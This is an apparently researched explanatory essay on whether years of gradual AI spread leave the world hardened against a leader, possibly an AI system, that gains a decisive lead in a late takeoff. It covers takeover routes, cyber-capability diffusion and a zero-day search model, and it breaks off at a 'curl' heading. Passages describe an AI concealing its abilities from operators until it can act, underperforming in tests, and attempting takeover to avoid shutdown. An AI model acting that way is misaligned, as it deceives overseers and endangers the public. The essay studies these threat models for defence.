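# Whether widely spread AI raises the bar for a late leader

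## What a late leader would want to do, and why earlier AI might stop it

AI risk researchers use "takeoff" to mean the transition from AI systems of roughly human ability to systems far beyond it. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) opens with a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over how fast this would happen. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built something like a human mind, it would reach unimaginable ability within a few years at most, and possibly within hours.

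Some forecasters now combine the two views. They expect AI to be widely spread and improve gradually for years, and then to accelerate suddenly at one company or in one state. This raises a question that doesn't arise under either view alone: would the gradual years leave the rest of the world too well defended for the leader to overpower?

### The scenario

Suppose AI improves steadily for ten years. Companies sell access to it, a few publish their models for anyone to run, and armies, banks, hospitals, software firms and criminals all use it. The longer this gradual phase lasts, the more widely AI spreads. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* includes a scenario in which AI fully automates AI research and development only by the end of 2045. By then AI has probably been part of the economy and society for some time, and China and the United States are about equally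 likely to be ahead. In an earlier scenario in the same piece, AI is already having mixed effects, which may include tools that help people work out what is true, propaganda that hinders them, faster science and a higher risk of biological attack.

Then progress speeds up sharply. The usual explanation is that AI systems start doing AI research, so better AI produces still better AI with less and less waiting for human researchers. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) thought that such steep acceleration, if it relied on a group's own private, fast-improving tools, could open wide gaps between competitors and concentrate the strongest capabilities in one leader. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, which condenses essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, vastly superhuman systems would follow about one year after AI that can do any remote job.

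The late leader is whoever is ahead when this late acceleration begins. It may be a company, a state, or an AI system acting on its own behalf. In the gradual phase, a six-month lead gave little advantage, because rivals could buy, copy or steal what they lacked. Once research accelerates, the same lead may amount to far more progress, and the leader has to decide how to use it before it runs out. It can keep selling its products, bargain from strength, or take decisive action, meaning a one-sided step that settles who controls advanced AI or the world.

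For some years after 1945, only the United States had the atomic bomb, but it did not use this advantage to conquer the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an American plan for the post-war order failed when Stalin recognised that the West could easily outvote his side on the United Nations Security Council. The article also reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that many of the things that keep human powers from pressing such an advantage would not restrain an AI system. For example, most people would refuse to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI whose goals reward resources in proportion to their amount might not.

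### What would count as decisive, and four ways to get there

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require that nobody can remove the dominant power afterwards.

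Drexler makes a similar point about another of Bostrom's terms, the "superpower". By Bostrom's definition, an agent has a superpower in an area such as software hacking, social manipulation, strategic planning or technology development only if its ability there substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. Drexler therefore separates superpowers from "supercapabilities", which are enormous by present standards but which several parties may hold at once. A system that could break into any computer of 2019 would have a supercapability. Whether it also had a superpower would depend on how secure computers were when it was used, and on who else had such a system.

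The leader's margin is how far it is ahead of everyone else in whatever decisive action requires, and the bar is the margin it needs for that action to succeed. A late acceleration raises the margin, while hardening raises the bar. Hardening means lasting improvements in defence that people make with the AI of the gradual phase, such as rewritten software, better disease surveillance or a better-protected nuclear force.

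Four routes cover most of what a leader might try, and each meets different defences.

A cyberattack would end the race by disabling rivals' AI. The leader's systems would look for zero-days (software flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender does not) in the networks of competing laboratories and data centres, break in, and then erase models, spoil training runs or damage equipment. This might tempt a company or a cautious government because it could be done without killing anyone. But the attack has to reach every rival that matters at about the same time, because a competitor with one surviving copy of its model and somewhere to run it can start again.

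A disarming military strike has a harder target. It aims to destroy or blind a rival's nuclear forces before they can launch, removing the rival's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after being attacked first. Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and the summary of his essays gives the mechanism as a massive speed-up across all of science and technology. That claim is about the leader's margin and does not settle what the other side may have built by then with slightly weaker AI.

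A leader could capture institutions from within, without an open attack. It could use persuasive AI on voters and officials, supply the advice ministers rely on, and run the software that agencies and armies use to do their work, until those who might object either fail to notice or are unable to act.

People fear the release of a pathogen mainly from a hostile AI, since human leaders and their own populations can catch the disease too. Releasing one would also serve to destroy people rather than rule them. The EA Forum entry notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, and an AI that could keep its own hardware running without people might have no need to rule them.

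A leader needs only one of these routes to work, so hardening has to be judged separately for each. A world with excellent software and poor public health has raised the bar on one route but left it low on another.

### Christiano: weaker AI will have changed the world first

The idea that gradual progress alters the leader's prospects comes mainly from "Takeoff Speeds", a February 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) reproduce its main steps in the transcript of a later exchange. Christiano argues that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. The slightly worse AI would itself transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great, so the incredibly intelligent AI would arrive in a world that earlier systems had already radically changed.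 He contrasts this with the fast scenario, in which weaker systems have negligible effects compared with the "real" one, and whoever builds the real one has a decisive strategic advantage.

Christiano made the claim testable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, or a little under 3% growth a year. A four-year doubling is about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling is 100%. A "slow" takeoff would therefore still bring upheaval, and would bring it sooner than a fast one. Alexander reports that Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

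If AI can do that much for growth, the argument goes, it can also help with defence. Alexander says the gradual path would let people see that something enormous was happening, test systems slightly below human level, and bring governments in before the danger peaked. No single actor except the largest governments and companies would have much control over the outcome. A related claim is that rivals would stay only slightly behind the frontrunner and form coalitions against it. Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrases this claim to dispute it.

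Christiano's essay falls short of a full hardening argument in two ways. First, it forecasts output, and a rich, fast-changing world is not automatically a well-defended one. The same weaker systems would also help attackers, and rapid change might leave more unfinished and badly secured machinery than before. Second, a world that takes four years to double its output and then accelerates almost vertically would still meet Christiano's condition. So even if he is right about growth, the late-leader scenario remains possible, and defenders may have had only a few years to use the new tools.

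### Drexler: preparation before the dangerous system exists

Christiano forecast a changed world. Drexler, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out what people would have to do with it. He pictures advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each performing particular tasks, among them the task of developing new services. Such a collection could reach superintelligent performance overall without containing any single agent with goals for the world. His conclusion is that a well-prepared world need not be vulnerable to a later takeover by superintelligent agents, even ones whose values differ from ours. The argument has four premises:

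1. AI services at a superintelligent level can exist before superintelligent agents do.
2. People could apply those services to make the world's defences more stable.
3. Preparation that nobody opposes can produce very strong defences, because a civilisation with such services could draw on enormous resources.
4. Defences that strong can hold problematic agents in check.

Drexler then proposes that AI systems play attacker and defender against one another in design competitions, with simulations that favour the attackers and far greater resources for the proposed defences. These competitions must be thorough enough to approximate a survey of every technology an attacker might invent. The defenders then build the winning defences, with spare capacity, before any threat appears. Afterwards they monitor physical capabilities to establish a reliable upper limit on what an untrustworthy party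 could do, and they keep enough force ready to stop it. Drexler prefers this to having one well-intentioned AI take control, partly because an attempt to take over the world, open or hidden, would be hard to make without provoking powerful actors to strike first.

The premises fit the late-leader scenario less well than the conclusion suggests. Drexler's defenders already have superintelligent services, whereas defenders in this scenario have only the AI of the gradual phase, which by assumption is weaker than what the leader holds after the acceleration. Premise 1 does not establish that weaker AI can build defences good enough to stop stronger AI. The argument also depends heavily on defenders being "unopposed". States compete throughout the gradual phase, and a government may well see a rival's surveillance and security measures as preparations against itself. Drexler knows this but explicitly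 sets aside questions of perception and politics, so he describes a prepared world without explaining how to reach it. He also allows that acceleration could concentrate capability in one leader, which would test the defences he describes.

The advantage of moving first carries over. Early defenders can choose where to defend and spend years preparing, and a later attacker has to beat what they built. This does not depend on the defenders having superintelligence, though the size of the advantage surely does.

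### Yudkowsky: the gradual years may change very little

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay line by line. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until the world abruptly ends, with no intermediate period of 30% or 3,000%. He granted that every great invention has precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology has even 10% of the effect. The Wright brothers' earlier machines were not aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of the speed. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet.

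Christiano responded to the chimpanzee case by arguing that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, whereas AI companies work directly on making AI useful and would find any easy improvement long before it could produce a sudden leap. Alexander finds the comparison awkward for Christiano but came away thinking it should not count for much.

Two of Yudkowsky's other points bear more directly on hardening. One is that institutions are slow. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day and the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designs one in an hour saves almost no time. He expected AI to be able to drive cars well before regulators would allow it on the roads. During the Covid pandemic, he saw alarmed governments continue at their usual pace and make little effort to build more vaccine factories once the rich countries had mostly supplied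 themselves.

A late leader may also have reason to lie low. An AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from its operators has every reason to do nothing suspicious until it can hide everything, so its behaviour changes suddenly even if its skill grows smoothly. In Alexander's example, an AI with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and needs 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, does best to wait a year. Yudkowsky adds that human operators have a similar motive, because showing a dangerous but not yet decisive capability would bring them unwelcome attention.

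Growth figures may also obscure progress that no one is trying to hide. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If the AI part is 1% of output and doubles within a year, it adds about one percentage point to that year's growth. The technology may improve steadily for years before total growth reflects it.

But if large technical changes can fail to show up in output, as in this last example, so can large changes in defence. The hardening argument needs much less than Christiano's four-year doubling, only that weaker AI does a few defensive jobs well and that people adopt the results. A software company can rewrite vulnerable code and send out the update without the kind of approval a medicine needs, and hardly any of that would show up in world output. Yudkowsky's objection does apply to his vaccine example, which is also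 a defensive job. Slow institutions look like a serious obstacle to hardening against pathogens and a smaller one to hardening software, at least where the owner of the system installs the fix.

Concealment does more general damage. Drexler's design competitions prepare the world for the attacks that defenders can imagine or provoke. If the most capable systems underperform in testing, or if the leader keeps its best systems to itself, the defenders practise against something weaker than what they will face.

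### What depends on the dispute

Buck Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, described how the disagreement affects research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. If takeoff is fast, the danger will never look much more obvious than it does now, so people who already worry about it will do most of the research. If AI is already a big deal before it becomes dangerous, industry will run into many of the problems in ordinary products and work on them for its own reasons, so the worried minority should look for the work industry won't do.

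The same distinction applies to defence. In a world like Christiano's, software vendors and health agencies would do much of the hardening unprompted, so it would be useful to ask which weaknesses nobody has a commercial reason to fix. In a world like Yudkowsky's, somebody has to fund the hardening deliberately, before the threat has appeared. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, also at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought it might be reasonable for technical safety researchers to assume a fast takeoff, because early work matters most in that case, but they treated the choice of overall strategic direction as a separate matter.

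If the gradual years do produce real hardening, "raises the bar" can still mean two different things. The first is that the window closes, meaning that on all four routes the bar is higher than any margin the leader could reach before its lead expires. This could happen through saturation, where defenders have covered every point an attacker could use and further effort gains nothing, or through retaliation that no strike can prevent.

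Or it can mean that some margin would still be enough, but that the attempt would require more sacrifice or risk. The leader might have to wait longer and use up part of its lead, divert computing power from research, or accept a higher chance of discovery, failure or nuclear retaliation. On this reading, whether the leader still tries depends on who is deciding. If hardening cut the odds of success from 90% to 60%, a government that stood to lose its country would probably hold back. An AI system that expected its operators to shut it down within weeks would have much less to lose by trying.

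## How AI capability spreads from the frontier to defenders

Weaker AI can make the world harder to attack only after defenders get it and use it to change something. A new capability starts at the frontier, the few companies with the most capable models, and usually goes through six steps. The developer's own staff use it first. The developer then offers it to a few selected outsiders, and later sells it to the public. Some months after that, another developer publishes an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify) with similar capabilities. Organisations then adopt the AI in some form. Finally, they put a defence in place by rewriting the code or changing the procedure that let an attack succeed.

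The steps overlap, and a capability can skip some of them, but each is delayed for its own reasons. Attackers skip most of the last two, since a criminal group doesn't need formal procurement or a regulator's approval. The cyber skill of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, went through most of these steps in 2026, and its progress can be dated.

### From internal use to public release

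Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026 but did not release it. According to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the company held the model back because it was good enough at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

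Outsiders know least about the period before such an announcement. A developer may hold a model back because it is still being tested, costs too much to run, could help criminals, or would reveal too much to competitors. For example, Google DeepMind disclosed a mathematics system in May 2026 that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists as unreleased. A late leader would have another reason to hold back its best model, because the model would be speeding up the leader's own research. If it did, nobody else could use that model for defence, and hardening would depend on what the leader's rivals could build themselves.

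Anthropic took the second step through a programme for defenders. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, eleven outside launch partners got access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

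Anthropic could restrict access to Mythos Preview, but it could not stop other companies from building models with similar hacking skills. Epoch AI gives 23 April, sixteen days after Mythos Preview was announced, as the release date of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which customers could use through OpenAI's servers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, called "The Last Ones", which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack and GPT-5.5 the second, and AISI concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models. The simulation had no defenders watching the network and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is better evidence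 that the two models had similar skills than that either could break into a well-run company.

After publicly releasing a closed model, the developer can still monitor use, block requests, ban customers or withdraw the model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Access to the strongest cyber skills is therefore still restricted, and an ordinary customer gets a model that may refuse some of the work a defender needs.

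### Open-weight copies

The next delay is the time another developer needs to train a model of similar ability and decide to publish it. Here that took less than five months. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find flaws by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the parameters for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls, and would give selected security partners access in the meantime. Z.ai released the parameters before the end of the month.

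It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published on Anthropic's website on 29 September, that models with similar capabilities had arrived. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had predicted this outcome, though the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Barry gave a lower estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October. GLM-5.3 scored on Epoch AI's cyber index where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two assessments may differ because the index combines many tests, while Anthropic's comparison rested on one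 ability, building a complete working attack without help.

Estimates of the lag for AI in general are shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about three months in October 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of overall capability. An 8-point gap is similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

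AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months. Testers gave models 70 separate tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a decade of experience, and also ran them against simulated networks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, did about as well on the separate tasks as the best closed models of February. On "The Last Ones", one of the simulated networks, it kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, also from February, until step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so by its measure the gap had narrowed. AISI warned that this did not predict how quickly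 open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

These figures don't show a steady trend. Epoch AI's overall lag grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026 while AISI's cyber lag shrank, and the two organisations use different tests. Each figure may also be inaccurate. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that testers who run open-weight models on other companies' servers may get worse results than the models are capable of, which would overstate the gap. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

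A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much weaker the follower is. In the summer of 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a benchmark that measures how far a model gets towards a full exploit of each of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI reported that Kimi K3 scored 32%, still better than GLM-5.2. A defender who relied on the best open-weight model that summer could have matched an attacker with a closed model of the previous winter on ordinary tasks, but been far behind on the hardest ones.

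Frontier models also keep improving while downloadable models catch up. On 1 December AISI published the results of a harder test on Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the test favoured the attackers because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI team responded to the intrusion, and a misconfigured router made the start easier than AISI had intended. Even so, by the time anyone could download a model close to April's frontier skill, the closed models had gone well beyond it.

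Lower prices favour the follower. AISI estimated that one long run against its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model that was somewhat weaker. At the lower prices, a small security team can afford to search far more code for vulnerabilities, but so can a small criminal group.

### Adoption, and the defences that follow

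The steps so far concern who can get the AI, but far fewer organisations use it, and fewer still use it for defence. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, August 2026). A corner shop counts as much as a bank in this figure, and the shop may be well protected because its software supplier uses AI on its behalf. Still, more than three-quarters of American firms reported no use of AI for any purpose, while several companies were selling it cheaply.

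In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such delays are normal. They separate the invention of AI methods from the products that people build on them, and both from adoption, which moves as fast as people and organisations can change how they work. Factory owners took decades to benefit from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines around them. Like Yudkowsky, Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to slow adoption further in fields such as medicine. They take slow adoption largely as a reason to expect AI's effects to be gradual and manageable. But it is bad for hardening, because an organisation that is slow to use AI for its ordinary business will probably be slow to defend itself with AI too.

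*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that the debate over whether AI favours attack or defence in cybersecurity mostly concerns a minority of companies. Large technology firms have well-staffed security teams, expect attacks from foreign governments and can quickly turn new research into better defences. Most firms are what Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge organisations", which run old software, have few security staff and install updates late. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

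Such neglect can be a reasonable gamble. Before AI, an attack needed skilled people at many stages, and there were far more vulnerable companies than people able to attack them, so most firms could expect to be left alone. Murphy and Stone expect AI to change this by making each additional attack cheaper and shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use. They think firms will respond mainly after suffering substantial damage, since companies tend to increase security spending after a breach. If they are right, these firms would be almost as exposed after the gradual phase as before it, unless attackers made good use of weaker AI during that phase.

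Even a well-run defender can lose time between writing a fix and getting it onto people's computers. Fixes for open-source programs are often public before the update ships, and anyone can study them to find the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the published fixes for the Firefox browser and up to two days to work on each of six versions. It produced a working attack on all six, using only what was public when each version came out. Similar attempts on Chrome failed. Both browsers now ship updates weekly, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough. They advise developers to keep security fixes private until they can ship them.

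Browsers are easier to defend than most other targets because one company can update hundreds of millions of copies over the internet. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, points out that hospitals cannot change their tactics in a week the way ransomware gangs can.

### The adaptation buffer and who gets to use it

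In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, used the term "adaptation buffer" for the interval between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. She argued that the cost of reaching a given level of AI falls so quickly that governments cannot permanently keep a capability out of the wrong hands. But they can know roughly what is coming and use the interval to prepare. AISI calls the lag of open-weight models behind the frontier "preparation time" for the same reason.

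Restricted release lets certain people use that interval. Between April and September, the partners in Anthropic's programme found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. The buffer for Mythos Preview's skill lasted a little under five months if GLM-5.3 counts as its equal, and longer by Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic's first partners had all of it. A company that had to wait for GPT-5.5 had about four months, subject to OpenAI's rules on use. Defenders who needed a model they could run on their own machines got GLM-5.3 at the same time as attackers, except for Z.ai's selected partners, who got it two weeks earlier.

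When a partner with access to the model repairs Linux or a widely used browser, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in countries that are competing with the United States over AI. A programme of this kind could therefore make a late leader's rivals harder to attack even if they never used the model. It does much less for software that only one organisation uses. Murphy and Stone note that companies often rely on so much of their own software that they need to do their own security work, however good their suppliers are. Military networks and the internal systems of AI companies, which a late leader would most want to break into, probably rely on software like this too.

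Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 partly as an answer to the restricted approach. Baptista and Chen reported its argument that open-source developers and smaller security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few companies with closed models should not control them. Z.ai has a commercial interest in this argument, but it has some force. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems broke into it in July 2026. Organisations outside the United States have a further reason to want their own copy of a model, because a supplier can withdraw access. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reports that Anthropic did so when Washington blocked foreign use of its Fable 5 model.

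The buffer's value depends on what would have happened without it. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and favours them, argued in the autumn of 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. Then, in late October, a wave of critical flaws in widely used software came to light, and people began calling it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view, though nervously, and conceded that "fine" understated the turbulence for anyone who had not expected any. He noted that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack and that people were already building the fixes.

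His quiet first month suggests that attackers also take time to adopt new capabilities, which lengthens the buffer. The October disclosures are harder to interpret, because a flaw may become public after a defender finds it or after an attacker exploits it, and many of these disclosures would be part of defenders' work to secure their systems. Neither observation is much evidence about the slowest defenders. Five months is long enough to repair a browser and send out the update, but few hospitals could replace an old records system in that time.

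## Whether weaker AI can secure software against stronger AI

To disable its rivals by cyberattack, a late leader would need to exploit flaws in the software they run. Defenders can use the AI of the gradual phase to look for those flaws first. The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending, and scholars of war have mostly treated it as a fixed property of a period's technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked how the balance changes when both sides invest more.

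In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest example, a country that walls off half its border gains little protection, because an invader can go around the wall. Finishing the wall doubles the total cost but far more than doubles the protection. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of eastern fortifications, along the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and the German plan of 1940 relied on the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much. Software flaws are like gaps in such a wall, except that neither side knows at the start where they are.

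### More searching helps attackers, then defenders

Their cyber model is about zero-days. An attacker gets one by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. Let N be the number of flaws in the software, and let A and D be the effort that the attacker and the defender put into searching, in units that each turn up one flaw on average. The attacker finds A flaws, or all N if A is larger than N, which is written min(N, A). The defender finds min(N, D) and misses the rest, a share of (N − min(N, D)) / N. If the two searches are independent, the defender has missed that same share of the flaws the attacker finds. Multiplying the two gives

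expected zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Of these, flaws the defender also found | Zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80 | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

At an effort of 20, the two sides rarely find the same flaw. When both efforts rise to 50, the attacker finds 30 more flaws and the overlap grows by only 21, so the attacker gains. Beyond 50, the overlap grows faster than the number of flaws the attacker finds. At 100, the defender has found every flaw.

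The formula also implies that an attacker needs an effort of N / (N − D) to find one zero-day on average. That is 1.25 units when the defender has found 20 of the 100 flaws, 5 units at 80, 20 units at 95 and 100 units at 99. The effort rises steeply as the defender nears the last flaw, but an attack becomes impossible only when the defender has found them all. A late leader with far more computing power than anyone else could probably supply 100 units.

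In some contests, attackers keep gaining as both sides build more. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires one interceptor at each incoming missile. If each interceptor works 80% of the time and every missile that gets through hits, ten missiles produce two hits on average and 100 produce 20. The ship could prevent this only by filling the air with so many interceptors that no missile got through, and the interceptors would probably get in one another's way first. Software is more promising for defenders because a program has a finite number of flaws and a repaired flaw is useless to an attacker.

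The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the period, and that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the one before until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern holds even if discoveries are correlated or searching brings diminishing returns. Correlation helps the defender, and they suggest that highly optimised automated tools may find the same flaws more often than human researchers working in their own ways. The assumption about new flaws matters more over a long gradual phase, since developers change their software all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that for defence to win in the long run, defenders would have to find a large majority of the flaws, and do so faster than new ones appear.

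The formula also treats a flaw as closed if both sides have found it, which assumes that defenders repair flaws as soon as they find them.

### Flaws that only a stronger model can find

In the formula, the two sides can differ in effort, but both can find any of the N flaws. A late leader might also be able to find flaws that nobody else's AI can recognise, however long it searches. Suppose some software contains the same 100 flaws, which the AI of the gradual phase can find, and 50 more that only the leader's AI can find. Once defenders have found and repaired all 100, the original formula gives the attacker no remaining flaws. The leader can still find the other 50, and defenders can't remove them by searching longer with the weaker AI.

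Hardening still leaves a leader that searched everything with 50 zero-days instead of 150. How much this reduction matters depends on what the attack needs. A browser, for example, runs a web page's code inside a sandbox, which has little access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over the page and another to escape the sandbox. If the remaining 50 flaws are scattered over many programs, the leader will lack some of the flaws it needs to break into certain targets. That could matter a great deal to a leader that has to reach every important rival at about the same time, but hardly at all to one that needs a way into a single company.

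The figure of 50 is invented, and the argument depends on the real number, which may be small. Many serious flaws are easy to recognise once a competent person looks at the right code, and they have survived because there was far more code than anyone had time to read. If most flaws are like this, a moderately strong AI that read all the code would find nearly all of them, leaving little for later models to find. But some flaws arise from the timing of several processes or from interactions between distant parts of a program, and each generation of AI might uncover subtler ones.

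A clean test would run a weaker model over a program until it found no more vulnerabilities, then run a stronger model over the same code. The browser Firefox and the data-transfer tool curl each provide part of such a test.

### Firefox

Mozilla scanned Firefox with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6 before it had access to Mythos Preview. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* (2026), those scans led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. Mythos Preview then identified 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.

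*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how Mozilla's engineers built a harness, software that sets an AI model a task and lets it use tools. They ran many copies of the model at once, each looking for a bug in one file. The model wrote test cases and ran them against the browser, which weeded out bugs it had only imagined. Staff then removed duplicates, judged each bug's severity and wrote the fixes, with more than 100 people contributing code. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It rated 80 moderate and 11 low.

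Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month during 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla's staff found the other 111. The staff found about a third of those 111 with Mythos Preview but for other releases, a third with other AI models in the same harness, and a third with older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed input until something breaks.

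Mozilla had not finished searching with Opus 4.6, so the rise from 22 flaws to 271 does not show that a defender who had finished would have left more than 200 for whoever got the next model. Mozilla built its harness only after fixing a first set of bugs that Anthropic sent in February, and it credits the surge to better techniques as well as better models. Opus 4.6 also found an "impressive amount" of previously unknown flaws when Mozilla used it in the new harness to look for ways out of the sandbox. Mozilla does not report a trial in which both models searched the same files with the same harness and budget. The 271 therefore include flaws that Opus 4.6 would have found with more effort, which belong among the first 100 in the example above, and flaws that it could never have found, but the published figures do not separate the two.

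Some of the bugs are evidence that years of searching with weaker tools can leave serious holes. One, in the code that draws border labels on web forms, was 15 years old, and another, in a document-processing feature, was 20. For years, fuzzers also missed a bug that a page could trigger with a table of more than 65,535 rows. But fuzzing is a different kind of search from reading code, so this is weaker evidence of how one AI model compares with the next.

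Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, and Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, concluded that defenders could "finally find them all". Jacobs, in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*, quotes him as saying that the tools cover, as far as Mozilla can tell, "the full space of vulnerability-inducing bugs". If he is right, there are almost no flaws that only a stronger model can find. But he was judging from flaws already found, and Mozilla's records would not include a flaw that both Mythos Preview and the best human researchers had missed. Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla's engineers wrote that they had not yet found all the bugs in Firefox.

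Another scan with a newer model would help to settle this. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Mozilla still finds and fixes security bugs with frontier models, and that many recent releases contained more security fixes. So the models had not run out of bugs to find by November. The newsletter gives no total comparable to the 271, and a count of public advisories would mislead, because Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory bug its staff find instead of grouping them as before.

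### curl

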